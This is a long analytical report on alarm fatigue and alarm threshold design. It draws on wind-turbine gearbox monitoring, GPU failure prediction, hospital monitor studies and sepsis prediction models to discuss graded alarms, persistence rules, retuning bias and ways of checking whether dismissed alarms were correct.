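*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared the two designs with 60 participants in the simulated plant. Both designs flagged 68 of every 100 containers. In one, all 68 alarms looked the same, and 43% were true. The other split them into 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 amber alarms, 29% of them true.

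When participants couldn't check the containers, the group with identical alarms acted on about two thirds of them. The group with split alarms acted on 99% of the red ones and 31% of the amber ones. If participants couldn't tell true alarms from false ones of the same colour, both groups would have repaired 18 to 20 of the 29 faulty containers flagged by the system, but the group with split alarms would have made about 13 unnecessary repairs instead of about 26. Splitting the alarms by colour therefore seems to have saved participants effort without helping them catch more faults.

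When participants could check the alarms, both groups made equally few mistakes. The group with identical alarms checked 92% of them. The group with split alarms checked 92% of the amber ones but only 37% of the red ones, and mostly acted on the remaining red ones straight away. This group also got more of its other work done. The time saved could matter more at a desk where each check takes half an hour than it did in the laboratory.

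Adding more levels seems to help less. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports an experiment with 44 students in which the same 68 alarms were either all identical or split into red, amber and yellow. On average, participants with the split alarms answered all 16 red ones, 12 of the 18 amber ones and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. They made fewer unnecessary repairs than participants with identical alarms, but they didn't miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that participants were treating a yellow alarm as no alarm, in which case a single stricter threshold would work as well. The later experiment by Zirk and colleagues supports this, since the stricter system led to fewer misses than either two or three levels of alarm.

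Not all the evidence favours graded alarms. In Colcombe's four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, they didn't make up for the harm that a lower threshold did to pilots' other tasks. Studies may disagree partly because their alarm levels stand for different things. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the related study by Wickens and Colcombe graded alerts by the distance between aircraft, which shows urgency more than likelihood.

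Grading could help a lot more on the gearbox fleet than in the experiments, because the fleet's alarms differ so much in quality. This table splits setting A's alarms into three bands and assumes operators respond to each band in proportion to its precision.

| Score | Alarms a year | Real faults | Precision | Faults acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above C's threshold | 137 | 100 | 73% | 73 |
| Between B's and C's | 368 | 40 | 11% | 4 |
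| Between A's and B's | 3,325 | 40 | 1.2% | Less than 1 |

Operators would act on about 78 real faults instead of 8, with the same model and the same alarms. Nearly all of the gain comes from separating the top band from the rest. The calculation also assumes that operators judge each band by its own record, but the experiments with rows of gauges suggest that distrust of the lowest band might spread to the others. Under the cost rule, only the top two bands are worth inspecting at €2,000 a visit, so the desk can limit that spread by keeping third-band alarms off the operator's list and storing them in each machine's history.

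### Persistence, cooldown and comparison with similar machines

A threshold treats each score separately, but alarm rules can also use a machine's earlier scores and the scores of other machines. A persistence rule raises an alarm only if at least N of the last K scores are above the threshold. After an alarm, a cooldown rule suppresses further alarms about the same problem for a set time. Peer comparison measures a machine against similar ones working under the same conditions.

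Persistence rules are very effective at removing isolated errors. Hourly scoring of the gearbox fleet at setting A's false-alarm rate produced 240 false alarms a day. If the rule requires two high scores out of the last three, and the errors are independent, only about one false alarm will get through every two days. But if a loose cable distorts a sensor's readings all day, the alarm will still get through after an hour, so the rule will do little for a desk whose false alarms come mostly from bad cables.

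The rule also delays true alarms. An hour's delay doesn't matter for a gearbox, but on a railway the scores come from detectors that are miles apart. The bearing at East Palestine gave only one clearly abnormal reading before the one that set off the radio alarm, so a rule that waited for a second abnormal reading would have suppressed the only early warning.

A cooldown can reduce repeat alarms without removing the first one, but a long cooldown is risky if an operator wrongly dismisses that first alarm. If the operator blames a gearbox alarm on a cable and the cooldown lasts a month, the gearbox can wear for weeks without another alarm. A sensible exception is to end the cooldown early if the score rises well above its level at the first alarm.

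Peer comparison deals best with errors that affect many machines at once. If a cold morning makes every gearbox on a wind farm look abnormal, none stands out from its neighbours. But a real fault shared by all of them, such as a bad batch of oil, doesn't stand out either. A monitoring desk that uses peer comparison therefore still needs some check on the group as a whole.

### How these rules worked in ByteDance's Falcon

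*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* describes Falcon, a system that combines all of these rules to predict failures of graphics processors at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Falcon compares each processor with up to seven others running the same task on the same host computer. This helps it tell whether one processor is failing or a heavy job is heating them all. A separate model for each type of fault then estimates the risk of a failure within six hours. Each type also has its own threshold, persistence rule and cooldown.

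The developers tested Falcon on 313 processors and counted a warning as correct if it came in the 48 hours before a repair ticket. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Each cell in the table gives precision, then hit rate. The number of faults in the test can be worked out from the hit rates.

| Fault type | Faults in test | Full system | No persistence | No cooldown | One model for all faults |
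|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory remapping failure | 26 | 61%, 42% | 29%, 69% | 50%, 19% | 21%, 81% |
| Unknown power error | 10 | 22%, 70% | 20%, 40% | 100%, 10% | 22%, 70% |
| High temperature | 15 | 63%, 80% | 57%, 53% | 14%, 20% | 35%, 87% |
| Uncorrected memory errors | 6 | 67%, 33% | 20%, 33% | 25%, 33% | 19%, 50% |

The first row is the most informative because it has the most faults. A remapping failure means that a processor can't replace a bad row of memory with a spare one. The full system caught 11 of the 26 failures with about 7 false alarms. Without persistence, it caught 18 with about 44 false alarms. Persistence prevented about 37 false alarms but missed 7 more failures, which is worthwhile only if a missed failure does less harm than about five false alarms. The developers judged the full system better by F1, a score that combines precision and hit rate but doesn't account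 for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Without cooldown, the hit rate fell for three of the four fault types, even though removing a rule that suppresses repeat alarms shouldn't make the system miss more faults. The most likely reason is that the developers retuned the other settings for each version, as their method normally does. If so, the figures show how well each version could be tuned on the available data and can't isolate the effect of cooldown. Chance also plays a large part because there were only 6 to 26 faults of each type. The 100% precision for power errors, for example, comes from one correct alarm.

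Using one model for all faults raised the hit rate for three fault types but lowered precision a lot. For remapping failures, the single model caught 10 more than the full system but gave about 70 more false alarms. The developers didn't test Falcon without peer comparison, so the contribution of peer comparison is unknown.

For the month-long deployment on more than 10,000 processors, ByteDance used Falcon only for remapping failures and chose a stricter threshold. The system scored the processors every 20 minutes and kept only the first alarm from each host in any 48-hour period. It raised 50 alarms, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. With so few alarms, the long-run precision could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The 10 false alarms are roughly one per 30,000 processor-days, which is between the false-alarm rates of settings B and C.

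ByteDance also responded to every alarm in the same way, so operators didn't have to decide whether to believe it. The company moved the work off the suspect host, then ran diagnostics and stress tests. Healthy hosts went back into service or stayed under observation. A fixed response like this makes the cost rule's assumption true, and it is practical at fewer than two alarms a day. It would be much harder to keep up with setting A's ten alarms a day if each needed a boat trip.

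### Ranked lists and alarm filters

A ranked list fixes the number of cases instead of the threshold. Each morning the model ranks all the machines, and operators look at the top few. If the gearbox desk listed two cases a day, it would see 730 a year, between the workloads of settings B and A. The workload is predictable, but even the top entry may be a healthy gearbox on a day with few faults, and real faults may be left off the list on a day with many. A minimum score solves the first problem, and letting the list grow when many scores are very high solves the second.

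Vautier and colleagues developed TAMIS, the system that produces EDF's daily report on its production forecasts. TAMIS scores each day's forecast against three years of history. They tested it on 6,931 hand-labelled days, of which 376 were abnormal. They measured accuracy by averaging precision over all possible thresholds, which gives a perfect ranking a score of 1. TAMIS scored 0.84 on the main dataset, 0.59 on hydroelectric plants and 0.56 on thermal plants, though the thermal score is based on only 12 abnormal days.

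EDF's experts reported that the daily report reduced alert fatigue and helped them decide what to investigate. Vautier and colleagues give no figures for either effect, such as how many listed cases the experts opened before and after the change. The case for ranked lists is reasonable but mostly untested. Most of TAMIS's false alarms came from conditions unlike those in its training data. When the developers trained it on the main dataset and applied it to thermal plants, accuracy fell by about a third, so a team that adds a new type of machine to a ranked list should expect more false entries at first.

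Another option is to leave the original alarms unchanged and filter them before they reach anyone. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the computer systems of a large internet company. Many of the company's alarms sound almost constantly or at the same time every night, whether or not anything is wrong. To find them, the developers add an imaginary alarm that sounds every minute, and a model learns which real alarms tend to occur with it. The filter then removes the alarms most similar to the imaginary one.

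In a three-day test on four systems, the filter removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alarms. On a gaming system with about 300,000 alarms a day, it left 15,000, or ten a minute, which is still 100 times EEMUA's limit for a control-room operator. The remaining alarms therefore go to a language model, which sends no alert if it classifies them as needing no action.

The filter also removes some alarms that matter. Yu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.92 for keeping critical alarms on the gaming system. Depending on how the errors divide between critical alarms removed and noise kept, the filter could be losing up to 15% of critical alarms. The researchers also used incident reports to define which alarms were critical, so a correct warning about a problem nobody reported counts as noise.

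The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced the whole system. This is a before-and-after comparison on one gaming platform, and the language model's summaries and suggested fixes may explain much of the improvement.

A desk that monitors gearboxes shouldn't copy this filter directly, because the filter treats a constant alarm as noise, while a persistence rule treats repeated high scores as a sign of a fault. An alarm that never stops in a busy computer system is probably badly set, but a daily alarm from a gearbox that was silent last month may well mean wear. A fleet filter would have to distinguish alarms that have always been there from those that recently started and persisted.

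### Why retuning can make thresholds worse

Thresholds don't stay right for long as machines age and models change, so a desk has to retune them from time to time. If it does this by checking which alarms turned out to be true, the results can be badly biased, because the desk's own decisions determine which outcomes it learns about.

Ignored alarms are the simplest case. Suppose operators at setting A act on 4.7% of alarms, chosen roughly at random. They inspect 180 gearboxes and find about 8 real faults, so the inspections give the correct precision of 4.7%. But if the database counts every alarm without a confirmed fault as false, it records only 8 true alarms out of 3,830, a precision of 0.2%. The developers would conclude that the model is about 20 times less precise than it is and might raise the threshold or replace the model.

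Successful repairs can also lead to mislabeled training data. A crew that replaces a worn bearing after an alarm prevents the failure that would have confirmed the alarm. If only failures count as faults, the weeks before the repair are labeled healthy, and the retrained model learns that those warning signs are harmless. Falcon could have this problem, since ByteDance retrains it on the last 100 days of data and takes processors out of use when it raises an alarm. ByteDance's engineers test those processors, which gives them reliable labels, but the labels help only if confirmed faults are recorded as faults in the training data.

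Ranked lists create a similar gap. At EDF, experts confirm or reject the listed cases, and Vautier and colleagues use their verdicts to retrain TAMIS. These verdicts cover only cases the model ranked high, so it learns nothing about abnormal days it ranked low. The developers recognised a related bias in their older labels, which contained only the kinds of anomaly that people had already noticed. They chose half of TAMIS's 20 input measures by adding artificial spikes, shifts and changes of scale to normal data and seeing which measures revealed them. A gearbox team could do the same, although the realism of its artificial faults would depend on how well the team understands what real faults look like.

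Complaints from operators push the threshold up. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (*Human Factors*, 2017) identifies two reasons why users often set thresholds badly: they react strongly to false alarms, and they find it hard to collect the information they would need. On a fleet, the benefits of a higher threshold also appear much sooner than the drawbacks. Moving from setting A to B cuts false alarms from about 70 a week to 7, which everybody notices. The change also adds 40 missed faults a year, but that is less than one a week across 10,000 gearboxes. These faults turn up months later in repair records, with no alarm to connect them to the change.

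With these costs, moving from A to B is the right decision if operators act on every alarm. The same complaints could then lead the desk to move from B to C. That would improve the desk's figures by raising precision from 28% to 73%, but, still assuming operators act on every alarm, the company would save about €0.7 million on inspections and lose €4 million on another 40 missed faults. If operators respond only in proportion to precision, however, moving to C saves money. The desk therefore needs to know how its operators respond before it can tell whether a complaint is a good reason to raise the threshold.

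Yu and colleagues had a language model propose changes to alarm rules and asked engineers to review them. The engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals. They approved 81% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only 25% of those to change thresholds and 11% of those to silence alarms at certain times. Before engineers saw a proposal, the system replayed old alarms to check that the new rule would keep every critical one. This safeguard is useful but depends on incident reports, so it can't protect alarms about faults that nobody recorded.

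Several simple habits reduce these biases. The desk can record "not inspected" as a separate outcome instead of counting the alarm as false, and ask crews to note the condition of a part before they replace it. It can also store every score, including those below the threshold. After a failure, the team can look up the highest score in the preceding months and see which thresholds would have triggered an alarm.

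Stored scores still reveal only faults that ended in a failure or a repair. To find the others, crews have to inspect some machines that raised no alarm, ideally those scoring just below the threshold. If the fleet runs at setting C, these are the gearboxes that score between B's threshold and C's, and about one in nine has a real fault. Finding one fault would take nine inspections on average and cost €18,000 at €2,000 each, well below the €100,000 loss it could prevent. If the inspections find far fewer faults than expected, the desk has evidence that the higher threshold is right.

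## Measuring whether alarms are heeded

Suppose the gearbox desk runs at setting B and receives 505 alarms in a year, of which 140 are real. The log shows that operators acted on 205 of them and dismissed the other 300. A manager might blame the dismissals on alarm fatigue. But if operators mostly dismissed false alarms, they saved the company a lot of pointless inspections. The totals in the log are the same in both cases:

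| | Alarms in the log | Real faults if operators choose well | Real faults if they choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 205 | 110 | 57 |
| Dismissed | 300 | 30 | 83 |

Hospitals have studied responses to alarms more closely than industrial companies have, but most of the usual measures in both settings record how often or how fast people respond without establishing which alarms needed a response.

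### What alarm logs leave out

The easiest measure is the acknowledgement rate, the share of alarms that somebody silences or marks as seen. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that staff acknowledged or silenced only 18.8% of alarms, but many of the others stopped by themselves. Hospital alarms are often too short for anyone to reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of the 565,413 alarms recorded in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

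Staff can also respond without touching the button. The monitor logs in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* recorded whether staff had silenced an oxygen alarm or it had stopped by itself, but not whether a nurse had made it stop by turning up the oxygen or moving the baby. A gearbox alarm usually stays on the list for days, so an unacknowledged one is more worrying than a short bedside alarm that nobody acknowledged, although an acknowledgement still proves only that somebody clicked the button.

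Response time is more informative, but it depends on what counts as a response. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit, nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, probably because handling the baby had set off many of them. Those alarms have no meaningful response time. On a fleet desk, a response could mean opening the data, making a decision or getting a crew to the turbine. If an operator opens a gearbox alarm within five minutes but waits two days for more readings before deciding, the response time is under five minutes by the first definition and at least two days by the second, though waiting may be the right choice.

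Unlike the acknowledgement rate, the share of alarms that lead to action doesn't count clicks, but an operator who sends a crew out for every alarm scores 100%. It also doesn't distinguish a real alarm that everyone ignored from one that needed no action, a limitation shared by the rule that Klopfenstein and colleagues use for intensive-care alarms.

### Why a high override rate may be correct

Doctors see on-screen alerts when they prescribe a drug that may interact with another, or when a patient is due for a vaccine or a test. The override rate is the share of these alerts that they dismiss without following the advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for high override rates. One is overload, in which clinicians get more uninformative alerts than they can sort through. The other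 is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. If overload is the cause, clinicians need fewer alerts, but if the cause is desensitisation, redesigning the alerts might help.

The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, a rate so low that it was hard to tell what made acceptance fall further.

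Clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% would be expected to accept about 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference.

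There was little evidence of desensitisation. Only one of six newly introduced reminders lost its effect after an early peak. It was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, but the results suggest that a desk should remove repeat alarms before redesigning its alarm screen.

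Ancker and colleagues didn't check whether the overrides were right, which wasn't feasible with more than a million messages. When clinicians overrode the first reminder for a patient, they also overrode 88% of the repeats. Overriding a repeat can be reasonable, for example if the patient refused a vaccine in January and the same reminder appears in March, so the 88% isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US patient-safety agency, points out that most drug warnings matter so little that clinicians should usually ignore them. Clinicians then risk ignoring the few critical ones too.

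A high override rate can therefore reflect either good judgement or dangerous neglect. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, nevertheless treats high override rates as the behavioural side of alert fatigue. By that standard, the gearbox operators would count as fatigued even if all 300 alarms they dismissed were false.

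### Checking which alarms were right

Finding out which alarms deserved a response takes a separate review. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from 461 patients in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. They counted 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent on-screen messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

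Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms, using the recorded heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the monitor's channels, produced 45% of the alarms. If all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were also false. A desk should therefore check whether a few assets are skewing its own precision figure.

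Many of the correct alarms also needed no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. A nurse who ignored all 168 would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed 12 life-threatening events in six patients.

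Separating fatigue from good judgement requires data on both the quality of alarms and how staff responded to those same alarms. Drew and colleagues measured the quality of the alarms but not the responses, and Ancker and colleagues measured responses without establishing whether they were right, so neither study can separate the two.

### Do false alarms slow nurses down?

Two video studies at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia collected both. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 children and their 36 nurses, with up to six cameras in a room. Reviewers watched 210 hours of video containing 5,070 alarms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a consultation, or should have done so but staff missed or misread it. Including the missed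 cases keeps neglected alarms from being counted as unimportant. By this definition, 13% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward.

The researchers timed how long nurses took to enter or look into a patient's room when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

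| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

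In intensive care, nurses' response times were longer across the whole range when there had been more alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. A desk that tracked only its median response time would have missed the slowdown on the ward. The bottom row is the least certain because it covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

Alarm fatigue would explain the pattern, but so would a heavier workload, since a child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may need more care. The nurse may also have learned, correctly, that this child's alarms seldom signal a real problem. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or for differences between patients.

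Their larger study, published in 2017, could adjust for such factors. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video in one unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. Other circumstances did:

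| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if none had |

Nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, which takes this as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. Of the hospital studies described so far, this one best separates fatigue from judgement, because it compares responses to alarms that mattered with responses to the rest. The results suggest that the alarms nurses ignored were mostly ones that did not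 need a response.

The evidence is still thin, since the average comes from at most 50 alarms. Nurses also responded a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, which looks more like tiredness than judgement. In rare cases, nurses misjudge which alarms they can ignore. PSNet cites a Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed patient monitors.

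Nurses also know a lot about their patients before an alarm sounds. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses and asked them to think aloud as they responded to alarms. Of 207 responses, 14 (7%) involved an alarm that needed intervention, and the nurses relied heavily on context to recognise those that did not. A remote operator who has never seen a particular gearbox has much less context, so the Philadelphia result is no reason to assume that operators dismiss the right alarms.

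Video review is also expensive. The neonatal study cites a cost of more than $300 per hour, so 551 hours would cost over $165,000. A fleet desk can time its operators' clicks for almost nothing, and its main expense is finding out whether the gearbox was damaged.

### What operators' own ratings measure

Asking operators is cheaper than inspecting gearboxes, but questionnaires about alarm fatigue record how people feel, and someone who ignores every alarm may feel fine. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said staff weren't tired of the alerts in the hospital's records system because the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. On a questionnaire, that hospital might show less alarm fatigue than one whose staff struggle to answer every useful alert.

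*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital with a 27-item questionnaire. It found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Perhaps exposure matters less than people assume, or the worst-affected nurses had cut their hours. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure whether anyone missed an alarm. Ratings are still useful for finding out what annoys people, such as an alarm message that nobody understands.

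Operators can also rate the alarms instead of themselves. EEMUA's guide for process plants includes a questionnaire that asks operators to put each alarm into one of five categories: action, check, noted, little use or nuisance. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) tested whether operators who receive the same alarm in the same circumstances rate it the same way.

Atkinson used a realistic simulator of a British process plant. The operators had come for refresher training, and all were qualified and had at least three years' experience. In one scenario, 13 operators rated 28 alarms. In the other, six operators rated 23 alarms, after Atkinson discarded a seventh operator's ambiguous answers. Each scenario took about 90 minutes, with two to four alarms every ten minutes.

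He measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and random ratings give about 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The operators reached 0.175 in the first scenario and 0.196 in the second, so their disagreement was more than 80% of what chance would produce. All 13 agreed that one alarm required action, but for another, two chose "action", three "check", three "noted" and five "little use".

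Atkinson suggests several reasons for the disagreement. The categories overlap, because an operator who acts on an alarm has also checked and noted it. The operators had no training in the questionnaire and had to fill it in while running the plant. The alarms themselves may also have been ambiguous, and if so, operators could respond differently to them in a real emergency.

The reviewers in San Francisco agreed much more often. Drew and colleagues had pairs of them judge 300 alarms twice, and they agreed on 95% (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). They had written criteria, a ten-week course in reading heart signals and all the recorded data. They also only had to decide whether an alarm was true or false, which is easier than judging how useful it was. Clear definitions and training probably help, but because the tasks differed, we can't tell from this comparison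 how much.

Many monitoring tools have a button for marking an alarm as useful or not. If operators agree as little as Atkinson's did, a single click depends heavily on who was on shift, and developers who retrain a model on these clicks will partly train it on the preferences of whoever clicks most. Averaging helps, but by the standard formula for combining ratings, about ten operators would have to rate each alarm to get from 0.18 to 0.67, and few desks can spare that many.

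A better button lets the operator record facts: which signals they checked, what they think caused the alarm and what they did about it. The crew can then record the condition of the bearing. To check whether the answers are reliable, two operators should occasionally classify the same few dozen alarms independently. If they often disagree, the desk needs better definitions before it uses the answers for anything else.

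### Two sepsis alarms

Hospitals also have sepsis alarms that work much like a fleet desk's. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Several models now score every patient in a hospital for sepsis, sometimes every 15 minutes, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Epic, an electronic health records company, supplied a sepsis prediction model to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model covering over 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alarms for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and its precision was 12%. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.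 Even correct alarms are close to nuisance alarms when they mostly repeat what staff already know.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, seemed to do far better. Henry and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals for two years. This table compares their results with those from the Michigan test.

| | Epic model, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
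|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | 7% | 2.1% |
| Hit rate | 33% | 82% |
| Alarms that were correct | 12% | Clinicians confirmed 38% of those they evaluated |
| Alarms that clinicians evaluated | Not measured | 89% |

TREWS probably had high uptake because its alarms were more often worth answering. *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, an American Medical Association article, reports that TREWS had a much higher hit rate and greater adoption than other AI tools. Suchi Saria, the studies' senior author, also developed the system, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

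But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Henry and colleagues found that differences between clinicians were the factor most strongly associated with whether they adopted the alarms. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alarms for complicated or unusual cases, where help might be most valuable. The 89% is the share of alarms they opened and judged, which may depend as much on training and screen design as on trust. The Michigan test evaluated only the model, so it has no uptake figure to compare with the 89%.

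### Why fast responses and good outcomes go together

In a second TREWS study, Adams and colleagues examined whether answering the alarm helps patients. They followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis. Those whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022).

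The quick confirmations may have saved lives, but the two groups probably differed in other ways. Clinicians confirm an alarm fastest when the signs are clear, and they would often have treated those patients promptly without it. A patient with unusual symptoms is harder to diagnose and may be harder to treat. A well-staffed ward may also answer alarms sooner and give better care in general. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but health records don't capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

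The same thing can happen with gearboxes. Suppose 100 gearboxes have obvious faults and 100 have obscure ones, and that 10% of the first group and 30% of the second will fail whatever operators do. Operators respond quickly to 80 of the obvious faults and 20 of the obscure ones. The quick-response group then has 14 failures in 100 and the slow-response group has 26, although response speed made no difference.

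The bias can also go the other way. If operators respond fastest to the gearboxes in the worst condition, quick responses will seem to cause failures. A fair test would choose at random who gets the alarm, or at least which sites get it first.

Trials like that are possible in hospitals. In a randomised trial published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, showing a sepsis warning to doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department led to earlier antibiotics. That is a useful result, but it does not show that fewer patients die.

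### How the Epic model performs now

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each health system tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Precision at that hit rate was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version, and the second version was better at every site.

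Those figures treat each visit as one case. But the model scores patients every 15 minutes, and staff who had to respond to every high score would evaluate 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At one site, precision was 26% per visit but 4% per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises earlier research for relying too much on one way of counting. A fleet desk can likewise count by alarm or by asset, and it should report both.

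The sites also differed a lot. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have caught a very different share of cases. Results varied even more in earlier tests of the first version, whose ability to rank patients by risk ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The 2026 results may still overstate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered tests for infection and given antibiotics, so they missed cases that nobody treated. An alarm could also prompt those orders, making the alarm look correct. The number of sepsis cases didn't rise after the hospitals introduced the second version, which is some evidence against this. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed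 sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of cases.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and over 100 organisations still used the first. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* noted in April 2026 that evaluations of the second version remained limited. The model has clearly improved, but its effect on patients is much less certain than its accuracy. Wong and colleagues didn't study whether the second version reduces deaths, and they call for research on that question.

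### Following up dismissed alarms

A fleet desk can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance which gearboxes to inspect. The most valuable step is to inspect a random sample of the alarms operators dismiss. A computer should draw the sample after the operator has decided, and the crew should get an ordinary work order, so that neither treats these cases differently.

The sample size depends on how rare a mistake the desk wants to detect. If a share q of dismissed alarms are real, the number of inspections that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one real fault is:

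n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q)

| Share of dismissed alarms that are real | Inspections needed | Cost at €2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 10 | €20,000 |
| 10% | 29 | €58,000 |
| 5% | 59 | €118,000 |
| 2% | 149 | €298,000 |

At setting B, the desk dismissed 300 alarms. If operators had dismissed them at random, about 28% of the dismissals would be wrong, and ten inspections would probably find at least one error. To detect a lower error rate, the desk could follow up 59 of the dismissed alarms, or about one in five, with inspections. If crews find no damage, the desk can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of its dismissals were wrong.

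Suppose instead that they find six damaged gearboxes. The best estimate is then that 10% of dismissals were wrong, or about 30 of the 300, though the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 60. The operators are choosing much better than chance, since they acted on about 110 of the 140 real faults that the model detected. The model missed another 60, so the desk caught about 110 of 200 real faults in total.

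The operators should dismiss fewer alarms, even if their judgement is good. Of the alarms they dismiss, 10% are real faults, and an inspection is worth its cost once that share reaches 2%. Inspecting the sample also saves more than it costs, because finding six faults early saves about €600,000.

### Inspecting assets that raised no alarm

Reviewing dismissed alarms can't reveal the faults that the model missed, and finding those by inspecting gearboxes at random is impractical. If each of the 60 missed faults develops unnoticed for three months, only about 15 gearboxes in 10,000 have one at any time. Crews would need to inspect about 2,000 gearboxes, at a cost of €4 million, to be 95% sure of finding even one missed fault.

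Adding a gearbox check to visits that crews are already making is far cheaper. If crews service every turbine once a year and check its gearbox each time, they should find about 15 hidden faults a year without extra trips. They must use a method that can find early damage, such as looking inside with a small camera, because a quick look at the casing would miss most of it.

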